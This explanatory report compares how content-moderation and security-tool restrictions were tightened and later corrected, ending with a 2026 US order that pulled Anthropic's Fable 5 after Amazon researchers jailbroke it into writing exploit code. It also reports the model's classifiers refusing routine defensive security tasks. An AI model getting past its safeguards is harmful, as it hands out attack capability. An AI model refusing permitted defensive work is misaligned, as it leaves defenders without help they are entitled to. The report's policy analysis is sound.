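In March 2020 YouTube sent many of its human reviewers home because of the pandemic and let software remove some videos without a person checking them. Although no scandal prompted this, the case is useful because YouTube became much stricter almost overnight for a reason that had little to do with what people were posting. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the stricter enforcement as a deliberate choice to put the community's safety first, which led to more removals than in any previous quarter.

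| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | over 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | over 160,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 49% |

The information on removals comes from Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020), and most of the rest comes from The Verge. The figure of 41,000 comes from GiddyUp, a marketing blog, but it is consistent with MyJoyOnline's report that half of appeals succeeded, roughly double the usual share.

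Creators appealed about the same share of removals as before, but they won twice as often. Appeals rose by about 159,000 from the previous quarter and reinstatements by about 119,000, or about three for every four extra appeals. This suggests the additional removals were much less accurate than the usual ones, as one would expect from a stricter threshold. However, YouTube had also added staff to handle appeals, and they may have judged cases differently.

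Nobody can work out the total number of mistakes from this. At least 160,000 of the 11.4 million removals, or 1.4%, were wrong. If the removals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the share would be 49%. That is hard to believe, because spam and scams made up 37% of removals in the first quarter and spammers have little reason to appeal. The true share could be almost anywhere between 1.4% and 49%.

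YouTube began bringing back more human reviewers by September 2020, still during the pandemic, because the software was less accurate. Two years later, Google (2022) reported about 5.6 million removals in a quarter, slightly fewer than before the change. Total removals also depend on what people upload, so this doesn't prove that every standard returned to its earlier level, but there is little sign that the tightening was permanent.

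### Meta raises its thresholds

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the clearest example of a company deciding to accept more risk. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (January 2025) that governments and established media had pushed for more and more censorship and that Meta would return to free expression. The restrictions he wanted to undo had built up over years, so no single incident explains them.

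Meta loosened its moderation in all three ways described in the previous section at once. It raised the level of confidence its systems needed before removing a post, improved some of its classifiers, and allowed more kinds of speech on subjects such as immigration and gender. It also stopped searching for many of the less serious violations and waited for users to report them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) gives mistaken removals as the reason. In December 2024 the company was removing millions of posts a day, not counting mass spam attacks, and estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes.

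Meta had halved its moderation mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025 and, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), had cut them by more than 75% by August. But a company that removes fewer posts will make fewer wrongful removals even if its judgement doesn't improve. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta took down 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier.

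The share of removals that were correct is a better measure of accuracy. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, worldwide. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at about 91% and 92% by mid-2026. Nearly one removal in ten was therefore still wrong, which is close to the low end of the error rate Meta estimated for December 2024. The two measurements may not cover the same posts, but accuracy seems to have improved much less than the fall in mistakes suggests. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* counts some 52.7 million posts wrongly removed from Meta's two main platforms in the third quarter of 2025 alone, or more than half a million a day.

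Some harms rose, as measured by prevalence, the share of views that go to posts that break Meta's rules. The prevalence of violent and graphic posts on Facebook went from 0.06–0.07% in late 2024 to about 0.09% in early 2025 and 0.20–0.21% by the second quarter of 2026, about three times the original level. Bullying increased slightly at first, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. The loosening didn't cause all of this. Meta attributes part of the later rise in graphic violence to changes in how its reviewers label samples, and the increase in 2026 to world events. But it says outright that graphic violence increased in the second quarter of 2025 because of changes it had made to reduce mistakes, which it would have little reason to admit if it weren't true.

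Meta estimates prevalence by having people label samples of posts, whether or not its filters caught them. The digital rights group SMEX suspects that the real increase was larger because a system that filters less will detect fewer violations, but that reasoning doesn't quite fit this method. Still, once Meta allows something it used to ban, views of it no longer count toward prevalence, even if the people it targets are no better off.

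Meta then tightened some of its limits again, so it had moved them in both directions within a year. It gave reviewers stricter guidance on graphic violence and adjusted its detection software. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) credits the software with a fall from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% at the end of 2025.

### What lasted, and why

| Case | What remained | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|
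| Terrorist video, 2017 | Automated screening; many videos came back | Weak ratchet at most |
| FOSTA, 2018 | The law, with a narrower reading by a court | Strong ratchet |
| Hacking lessons, 2019 | The rule; the best-known channel came back | Unclear, with no known incident |
| Pandemic automation, 2020 | Little or nothing visible | Reversal |
| Meta, 2025 | Many older rules, with looser enforcement | Partial reversal |

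FOSTA is the best candidate for a strong ratchet because Congress kept it even though its original target had gone before it took effect and prosecutors barely needed it. Its supporters would reply that trafficking continues, so the reason for the law does too. That argument is stronger for terrorist video because Christchurch showed that the danger remained. The 2017 case is therefore a weak ratchet at most, even though the screening has lasted.

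Laws probably last longer than company policies because they are harder to reverse, though one law and four company policies are too few to establish this. Zuckerberg could announce a change and have it running within weeks, whereas repealing FOSTA would take majorities in both houses of Congress, and each member who voted for repeal would risk being accused of helping traffickers. Governments can also make a company's restrictions harder to undo. TRT World's *YouTube takes down hundreds of Palestinian rights videos after US sanctions* reports that in 2025 YouTube deleted more than 700 videos and closed the accounts of three Palestinian human rights organisations after the United States imposed sanctions on them. Pointing out a classifier's mistake on appeal wouldn't restore those accounts, because the sanctions would still apply.

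Evidence of error alone seems to have brought a reversal only in the pandemic case. YouTube had called that change temporary from the start, and the people it hurt included creators whose videos earn the company money. Evidence of Meta's errors had been available for years. Al Jaloud and colleagues noted in 2019 that Facebook admitted to a high error rate even with human review. But Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said publicly that the rates were too high only when Donald Trump was about to return to office, according to The National News Desk. The mistakes were real and gave Meta a good argument for change, but the timing suggests a political motive. EFF, a civil liberties group that had complained about wrongful removals for over a decade, welcomed Meta's plan to reduce them but doubted the company was sincere. GAO's findings on FOSTA led to no change, and there was no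 comparable political shift behind them.

### Removed posts and refused prompts

The Syrian Archive could count lost videos because it had kept copies, and Human Rights Watch could count dead links in its own reports. Refused AI prompts are harder to count because they usually leave no public trace. The user knows about the refusal, and the provider may have a log.

The nearest social media equivalent to a model's refusal is a post that a filter blocks during upload. A European war-crimes investigator told Human Rights Watch that a removed post almost always leaves some trace, because other people have mentioned it, while blocking a post before it appears may end the inquiry. Researchers can partly get around this problem by repeatedly asking a model the same questions. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracks models' refusals on social questions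 over time. This can show that a model has become stricter on those questions, but not how many real users it turned away.

Appeals against AI refusals would also be harder to judge than appeals against video removals. A reviewer can watch a removed video and look up where it came from, but someone who reads a request for an exploit still doesn't know who owns the server. Late corrections would be less useful too. YouTube once restored a video two years after removing it, when it could still serve as evidence, but a defender who is refused help can't wait that long.

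## What happened when governments and platforms restricted security tools?

Governments began trying to separate attack tools from defence tools long before AI companies did. Their rules are public, unlike a classifier's settings, so outsiders can see which wording restricted defenders and what later replaced it.

### How a control on spyware reached defenders

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on which weapons and sensitive technologies to put under export controls. It had 41 members in 2015. Members adopt changes by consensus each December, and each country then writes them into its own rules.

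In 2011 and 2012 journalists and researchers reported that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software from European companies. In one case, researchers found a British-German firm's spyware in emails sent to activists in Bahrain. In December 2013 the Wassenaar members responded by expanding their list to include equipment for large-scale monitoring of internet traffic and anything used to make or run "intrusion software".

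Their definition of intrusion software has two parts. The software must be designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat the protections that stop a computer from running unsafe code. It must also extract or change data, or divert a program from its normal course so that it runs instructions from outside. Spyware fits this definition, but so do many exploits, which work by getting past those protections and making a program run outside instructions. The administrator in the first section, who wanted a short test to prove that a web server was vulnerable, may well have been asking for intrusion software.

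The members controlled the products that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the "technology", or know-how, needed to develop it, but not intrusion software itself. The control on know-how was especially awkward for defenders. A researcher who discovers a flaw will often explain to the software's maker how to exploit it, since the maker may not believe or understand the report otherwise. That explanation is know-how for developing intrusion software, and sending it to the maker's engineers in another country is an export.

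Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped renegotiate the controls, says the wording accidentally covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Her account appears in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, which is not a neutral source because it argues against the 2026 export order on Anthropic's models, but the definition supports her on this point.

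Privacy International, a human rights group, had cautiously welcomed the 2013 controls. But in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*, it explains that an export list needs a clear, objective description of each item, which is hard to write when surveillance products resemble legitimate ones.

### The American draft of 2015

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, published its version of the controls in May 2015. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) made clear that they covered defensive work. It listed penetration-testing products that use intrusion software among the controlled items and counted "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" as controlled know-how.

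Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada. BIS promised to look favourably on sales to most foreign branches of US companies, to business partners in some friendly countries, and to the governments of four close allies. By default, it would have denied licences for anything with "zero-day exploit capabilities". A zero-day is a flaw for which no fix exists yet, often because the software's maker hasn't heard of it. Makers most need to learn about these flaws, and the ability to demonstrate one makes a tool useful to them as well as to spies.

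BIS estimated that the paperwork would take 58 minutes per application. That estimate excludes the wait for a decision, the part that would have hurt incident responders. BIS could also request the parts of the source code that performed the controlled functions.

BIS admitted in the draft that it did not know what impact the rule would have. It asked companies how many more licences they would need, and whether the rule would harm their "legitimate vulnerability research". BIS did not have to ask, because US law exempts rules on military and foreign affairs from the usual duty to consult. The draft received 264comments, according to the Federal Register (2015), the US government's official journal. The law firm Arent Fox's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items* lists what the industry faced, including many more controlled items, fewer exceptions and tougher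 treatment of licence applications.

BIS never put the draft into force, so the comments prevented an American restriction rather than reversing one. Defenders in the United States never had to work under the 2015 rules, though defenders in countries that had already adopted the Wassenaar wording had to comply with it.

### The exemptions of 2017 and the rule of 2021

The United States asked the other members to change the wording. Luta Security describes years of negotiation by a US group of technical experts that included Moussouris. In December 2017 the members agreed that the controls on know-how would not apply to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. Vulnerability disclosure covers finding a flaw and reporting it to, or analysing it with, the people responsible for fixing it. Cyber incident response covers sharing necessary information about an incident with the people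 responsible for dealing with it.

Both exemptions depend on who receives the information and why, not on what it says. The same description of how to exploit a phone can be exempt when a researcher sends it to the phone's maker and controlled when the researcher sells it to a spyware company. The original definition had failed because it relied on what software does to identify dangerous software, and the exemptions solved that problem.

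BIS issued a new rule in October 2021. The Commerce Department's stated aim was to ensure that American companies "are not fueling authoritarian practices" (quoted in a law firm's alert, *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools*, 2021). The rule included a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets companies send the controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence. BIS asked for comments again (official abstract reproduced in Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security October 21, 2021*, 2021). It then postponed the start from January to March 7, 2022 (Mohawk Global, a trade consultancy, 2022), and in May it adjusted ACE in response to the comments (KPMG, *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items*, 2022).

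Under the 2015 draft, a company would have needed a licence for almost any foreign customer. It could now sell to most of them without one, but it still has to work out whether each sale qualifies. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) warns that ACE depends so heavily on the facts of each case that it helps with only a narrow subset of exports. DLA Piper is a law firm that earns money by advising on such rules, but the burden is real, and it is heavier for a researcher working alone than for a large security company with its own lawyers.

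Before 2013 the Wassenaar list had no entry for intrusion software. It now has one with exemptions, so the controls were loosened but not removed. Whether that makes them a ratchet depends on whether the danger that prompted them has passed, and spyware sales did not stop. In November 2021, two weeks after the new rule appeared, the Commerce Department blacklisted NSO Group, an Israeli company whose spyware governments had used against journalists and activists. The danger therefore remained, which counts against calling the controls a ratchet. NSO's success could also suggest that the controls did little to hinder the companies they were aimed at, but this is weak evidence about sellers in Wassenaar countries because Israel is not a member.

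### What the controls cost one contest

The best-documented harm from the 2013 wording was to a hacking contest called Mobile Pwn2Own. Security researchers there win money by breaking into phones in front of the organisers, and the phones' makers then learn how it was done so they can fix the flaws. Hewlett-Packard (HP) had sponsored the contest through its Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to manufacturers. In September 2015 HP pulled out of that year's contest in Tokyo.

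HP blamed the "complexity of obtaining real-time import/export licenses" in a statement quoted in SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*. Contestants fly in from several countries and finish their exploits at the last minute, so nobody can describe the exploits on a licence form weeks in advance. Goodin (2015) reports in *Pwn2Own loses HP as its sponsor amid new cyberweapon restrictions* that the organiser, Dragos Ruiu, said HP's lawyers had spent more than $1 million studying the changes.

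Ruiu (2015), in *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12): PWN2OWN Mobile first casualty of Wassenaar*, blamed Japan's implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement and said the contest would go on. Ruiu had ordered a cage to block the phones' radio signals and was looking for other sponsors for the prize money. Threatpost reported that HP had sponsored a sister contest in Vancouver that spring, which fits the view that national implementation mattered as much as the agreement itself.

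HP's withdrawal shows that the controls deterred a well-funded defender that had taken legal advice. We can't tell from it how many smaller researchers kept quiet about a flaw or gave up on a project, because they had no sponsorship to withdraw and no reporter asking why. The damage to the contest did not last. *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo* (Gorenc, 2017) announced in August 2017 that the Zero Day Initiative, by then under a new owner, would run the contest in Tokyo that November with more than $500,000 in prizes. The Wassenaar members had not yet agreed on their exemptions, so the exemptions can't explain the return. Presumably the organisers had found a way to comply with the old wording.

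### Germany's hacker paragraph

Germany's parliament passed Section 202c of the criminal code, known in Germany as the hacker paragraph, in 2007 to carry out a European convention on cybercrime and an EU decision, not in response to an incident. The section set a penalty of up to a year in prison for preparing certain computer offences by producing, obtaining or passing on "computer programs whose purpose" is to commit them. The government argued that hacking tools had become so easy to download and use that their spread was a danger in itself.

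The word "purpose" is difficult to apply to software. The Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, and the Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI), Germany's society of computer scientists, both argued that a program has no definite purpose apart from the situation in which somebody uses it. Nmap, for instance, shows which computers on a network respond and what they are running, which helps intruders look for a way in and administrators find what they have left open.

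Parliament heard these objections before it voted. The chamber representing the German states called the offence very broad and asked whether it protected people who test security in good faith. A committee of the other chamber questioned experts in March 2007. The government replied that the wording already excluded dual-use tools, and the text passed without amendment. The convention that Germany was implementing has a paragraph excluding authorised testing and the protection of computer systems, which Section 202c lacks.

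Three people challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court: a manager at a penetration-testing firm, a professor who gave students security tools, and a Linux user who had installed nmap. In *2 BvR 2233/07* (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2009), the court declined to hear their complaints because none of them was breaking the law. It held that the law covers a program only if its developer made or modified it to commit the listed offences and that intention shows outwardly, for example in the program's design or advertising. A program that is merely suitable for crime, even especially suitable, is not covered. The court added that penetration testers may obtain genuine malware, even from a dubious forum, for a test the system's owner has agreed to.

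The complainants lost their case in May 2009, 21 months after the law took effect, but the ruling gave them most of what they wanted. Until then, testers had only a vague word in section 202c and the government's assurances to go on. Because they risked prison, they had to act on what a court might decide, even if the government had been right all along that the law didn't threaten legitimate testers. The Chaos Computer Club told the court that the law had caused great uncertainty in the industry and had done nothing significant to keep such programs from criminals, who could get them from abroad.

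The ruling also helps only those who have permission, which can be hard to get. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a GI white paper (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), cites a study in which more than half of the people responsible for IT products did not answer a request to test them. An independent researcher who tried something similar heard back from 15%. A car or a power plant contains parts from many manufacturers, and a tester may need consent from each.

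A researcher without permission can also violate section 202a, which punishes getting past a security barrier to reach someone else's data. The section makes no exception for good intentions, so reporting a flaw can mean admitting a crime. A programmer who found customer data exposed by software from the company Modern Solution was convicted. Petersen and colleagues place the conviction under section 202c, while heise online's *CCC* cites section 202a. Section 202a is more likely because both sources describe a case about access to data. In another case, the security researcher Lilith Wittmann faced a criminal complaint after reporting a serious flaw in an app belonging to the CDU, one of Germany's main parties. According to Rudl (2026), in *Raus aus der Grauzone*, Wittmann had given the party time to fix the flaw before going public, and the matter ended without serious consequences.

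Petersen and colleagues say such cases lead volunteers to report flaws to the national cybersecurity agency or the Chaos Computer Club instead of the manufacturer. Those organisations then receive more reports than they can comfortably handle. A count of prosecutions would not include this burden on defenders.

Germany has come close to reform more than once. In November 2024 the justice ministry drafted a bill that would have separated security research from crime and lengthened sentences for attacks on critical infrastructure (BMJ, 2024). It would have left section 202c unchanged, because the minister thought that changing the other sections would protect researchers enough. The government fell before parliament could pass the bill. The next coalition promised legal certainty for security research, but by late August 2026 Rudl had found only a vague statement of intent. The head of the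 national cybersecurity agency has also called for decriminalisation. The ministry told heise online that it was studying the question and could not give a timeline (*Hacker Paragraph*).

Section 202c has been interpreted in German defenders' favour since 2009, but its maximum sentence has doubled. The version quoted in *Positionspapier* (2024), a paper on the subject by the small party Partei des Fortschritts, sets the maximum at two years, up from one.

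### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

On March 2, 2021, Microsoft released fixes for flaws in Exchange, its email server software. Attackers were already using the flaws to break into organisations around the world. About a week later, a researcher named Nguyen Jang posted a working exploit for them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. GitHub removed the exploit and told Jang that it broke the site's rules.

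Researchers quickly accused GitHub of suppressing legitimate research because it embarrassed the site's owner, Microsoft, as Vumetric's *GitHub's new policies allow removal of PoC exploits used in attacks* (2021) recounts. GitHub said its rules forbade exploits for flaws that attackers were using at the time, according to TechRadar's *GitHub reveals cunning plan to identify malware and exploits hosted on platform*. Outsiders can't tell how much Microsoft's interests counted, but the stated reason was a good one. Many organisations had not yet installed the fix. They didn't need an exploit to install it, but criminals who couldn't write their own could use a public one the same day.

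The case against removal is that the most capable attackers already had their own exploits, while defenders wanted one to test their fixes and learn what an attack looked like. An exploit is most useful to criminals in the first weeks, when many servers are unpatched, but researchers can learn from it for years, which is a reason for a short delay. Nobody seems to have measured whether taking down Jang's copy prevented any break-ins.

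GitHub's *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021) invited comments until June 1 on draft rules published at the end of April. People could comment in the public system that programmers use to propose changes to each other's code. The draft tried to separate actively harmful content from "at-rest code" for research. It was poorly received, and SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Community Unhappy With GitHub’s Proposed Policy Updates* reported the objections.

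GitHub announced the final version on June 4 in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021). It is much more favourable to researchers. It explicitly permits dual-use security work and says GitHub will "assume positive intention" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2021), with an exception for ongoing attacks that use GitHub itself to deliver exploits or malware. Read literally, the new rule would leave an exploit like Jang's online unless attackers were fetching it from GitHub, so the company abandoned its earlier justification for the removal. It also set up an appeals process, according to The Daily Swig's *Coding platforms explicitly permits proof of concept exploits*.

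The correction took about three months, and GitHub's current policy still allows dual-use content. It bans only direct support for unlawful attacks that cause technical harm. GitHub's rule change also protects researchers whose complaints nobody would have reported. By contrast, YouTube restored a hacking teacher's videos in 2019 without changing the rule behind the mistake.

### Encryption and good-faith research

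Two older American restrictions loosened much more slowly. During the Cold War the United States controlled exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon, even as banks and software companies came to depend on it. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's more lenient list, and in 2000 the government let companies export most of it after a technical review. By then foreign companies were selling strong encryption, and American software firms were losing sales to them.

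Exporters still have paperwork to do, but by 2015 most encryption products qualified for a standing licence exception, as BIS noted in its draft rule on intrusion software. That rule would have removed the exception for penetration-testing tools that contained encryption. BIS expected to offset this with broad licences, but defenders would have had to seek licences, which officials could refuse, for exports that the exception already allowed.

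The other restriction is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which bans unauthorised access to computers and, like its German counterpart, has no exception for research. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, meaning work done to find or fix a flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. A later administration could withdraw this instruction without Congress, and it doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher.

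### What the corrected cases share

| Case | Trigger | Restriction | Group harmed | Correction | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar, 2013 | Reports of spyware in repressive states | Export controls on intrusion tools and know-how | Researchers, incident responders, contest organisers | Exemptions for disclosure and incident response | 4 years |
| Section 202c, 2007 | European agreements; no incident | Ban on programs meant for computer crime | Testers, teachers, independent researchers | Court's narrow reading; text not reformed | 21 months for the reading; 19 years and counting for the text |
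| GitHub, 2021 | Attacks on Exchange servers | Removal of an exploit | Researchers who publish exploits | Policy allowing dual-use code | About 3 months |
| Encryption exports | Cold War security policy | Licences for strong encryption | Software companies and their customers | General exception after review | Decades |
| US anti-hacking law, 1986 | Growth of computer crime | Ban on unauthorised access | Independent researchers | Instruction to prosecutors | 36 years |

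Of the five cases, only the Wassenaar controls and GitHub's removal followed anything like an incident, and they were among the faster to be corrected. Encryption controls and the American hacking law were the slowest to loosen, and neither followed a single scandal. If incidents tightened restrictions for good, we would expect the opposite. But five cases are very few, and the older restrictions date from a time when far fewer people worked in computer security.

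Organised experts took part in nearly every correction, but neither their involvement nor formal consultation guaranteed one. In Germany, GI has criticised section 202c since 2007, and parliament heard from specialists before passing it. Consultation seems to have worked best when the people asking were unsure about their own rules. BIS had written that it did not know what effects its rule would have, and GitHub had just been through a public dispute, whereas the German government was confident that its wording already protected legitimate testers.

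A regular opportunity to reopen the rule also helped. The Wassenaar members revise their list every year, so the Americans could bring the matter back until they succeeded, even though any change needs the consent of 41 governments. A parliamentary majority could amend section 202c, but no timetable obliges German politicians to reconsider it, and those who do so have to find parliamentary time and explain why they are going easier on hackers. The ministry's 2024 bill combined protection for researchers with longer sentences for serious attacks, which might have made the change easier to explain.

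Narrow exemptions were the most common remedy. The Wassenaar members kept their controls but exempted two activities, and the Justice Department did much the same for good-faith research. Officials can agree to such an exemption without saying that the original restriction was a mistake, and can point to the exemption's limits if something goes wrong. Petersen and colleagues want Germany to take a similar approach by making the researcher's intention a central test. Rudl reports that GI prefers Poland's model, which explicitly exempts people who act solely to secure a system.

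These exemptions would be harder for an AI provider to copy, because they depend on facts that do not appear in a prompt. An exporter knows which company is receiving a vulnerability report, and a German penetration tester can show a court the contract. A trusted access programme can supply some of these facts, but it can't check every server that a verified user later asks about.

Defenders also need to know what they are objecting to. The 264 comments to BIS and the edits to GitHub's draft were possible because both organisations had published the wording. AI companies publish their usage policies, but many of the restrictions users encounter depend on a classifier's threshold, and nobody outside the company can propose a better threshold without knowing the current one.

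## What did the US order against Claude Fable 5 change?

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, its most capable public model, because of a jailbreak. The model came back less than three weeks later with an extra classifier trained to block what the jailbreak allowed. The link between incident and restriction is unusually direct. But security workers were already joking about how much Fable blocked before the government acted, so the order can explain only part of the blocking.

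### A cautious launch

On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary testing scheme for powerful models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the order, nothing in the scheme authorises a compulsory licence.

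Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, on June 9. The agencies still had more than seven weeks to finish the scheme, but Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials had told Anthropic the launch would be the first test of the executive order. The same day, Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, its programme for vetted partners.

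At launch, Anthropic said it had tuned Fable's safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". The safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. An Anthropic representative quoted in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) acknowledged that some legitimate security work could go to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected this to happen less often as testing continued.

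Anthropic sorts security requests into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign ones, according to IT Brief New Zealand. It designed Fable's classifiers to stop high-risk dual-use requests and prohibited ones, such as requests for help with ransomware. Anthropic later explained that the classifiers' safety margin, already its widest ever at launch, also catches some low-risk and benign requests.

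Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets the user only into the safety margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous task, and a universal one unlocks a range of dangerous tasks.

Security workers immediately reported online that Claude Fable 5 would not do basic defensive tasks, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. By June 12, Anthropic was citing the complaints as proof of its caution. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the safeguards were so strong that many users had called them "overly broad".

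Anthropic could respond quickly to complaints when it chose to. Goldman (2026) reported on June 10 that the company had dropped its policy of covertly limiting Fable's help with AI research. It kept limits of that kind but agreed to tell users when they applied. It did not change the security safeguards as quickly, though it had promised to reduce their false positives.

### The shutdown and the return

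Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had researchers testing Fable that week. They found a way past its safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how a flaw could be exploited. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those of Anthropic's rivals.

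At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 1 p.m. on June 12 the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company did not comply, and at 5:21 p.m. it received an export-control order that barred any foreign national from using either model without a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all users worldwide.

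The government apparently wanted the worldwide shutdown. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, after realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity, had already reached the same conclusion in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*.

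Some of the most closely vetted defenders lost access too, because the order also covered Mythos 5. Scientific American reports that Mozilla used an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in a single release of Firefox.

On June 14 Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. People kept signing it, so reports give different totals. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported over 40 signatories that evening. SC Media counted 126 soon afterwards, including at least 26 current or former heads of security, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported nearly 150 about two days after publication.

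Four members of Congress also wrote to Lutnick. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the capability that worried the department was unique to Anthropic's models and whether the department had tested other companies' models by the same standard. They understood that the department had relied on a rule about military intelligence and asked what facts justified using it.

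On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1.

### Was the government right to step in?

Officials had a serious security argument. Anthropic had said models of this class were too dangerous to release without safeguards, and within two days of the launch a partner had found a way past them. If American researchers could do that, a hostile state could too. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), one official said the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks.

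The Center for AI Safety, a research group, accepts part of this reasoning. Its *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if users can easily bypass the safeguards on such a model, the public version could carry risks large enough to justify intervention. A jailbreak that reaches only the safety margin doesn't meet that condition, because it doesn't give anyone the dangerous abilities.

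Anthropic's tests suggest that this one did not. Eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, produced the same exploit demonstration as Fable. Several less capable models found the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the open letter's signatories also said that other models could do the same work. The Kimi result most weakens the government's case, because anyone can download Kimi and run it without its developer's controls.

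These tests show that what Amazon obtained was nothing special, but they do not rule out that the technique could unlock more. Fox Business reports that officials believe the technique opened the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic denies this, and Stamos said Amazon was making no such claim. The official who spoke to Axios said the government ran its own tests, but Axios reports no results from them.

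Katie Moussouris, who helped correct the Wassenaar controls, appears to have been the only outside expert to read Amazon's report before the US controls were lifted. She said the disputed behaviour was ordinary defensive work (finding flaws, fixing them and checking the fixes) and predicted that any attempt to block it would weaken the model for defenders. Moussouris is a committed opponent of the order, and Anthropic chose her to review the report, but its description of the technique is consistent with hers.

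Most of the letter's other signatories had not seen the report they were judging. Zack Korman, who co-founded a security start-up, complained that the letter contradicted itself and pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos. Davi Ottenheimer opposed the order but criticised signatories who had earlier presented Mythos as a threat and now played down its abilities. These objections do not undermine the signatories' main argument, because it concerns what Amazon's researchers obtained from Fable.

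Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thinks some export limits on AI could be justified, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about whether national security was the real reason for the order. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. One person familiar with the administration's thinking said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the dispute might come down to an "attitude fix", though a change in attitude would not obviously reduce a technical danger.

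David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, denied any connection with the earlier disputes, according to Tom's Hardware. Officials complained that Anthropic had dismissed the warning, while people close to the company said it had never refused to fix anything. Two other events are better evidence against a purely personal motive. Officials had threatened export controls around the start of June, before Fable's launch, after learning that an organisation they linked to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. In early July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also on hold while the company held daily talks with the government, even though its chief executive was on much better terms with Trump.

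The jailbreak triggered the order but was not its only cause. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, write that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. Some restriction might have come without the jailbreak. The new classifier is easier to attribute to the incident, because Anthropic built it to block the behaviour in Amazon's report.

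### What the new classifier does

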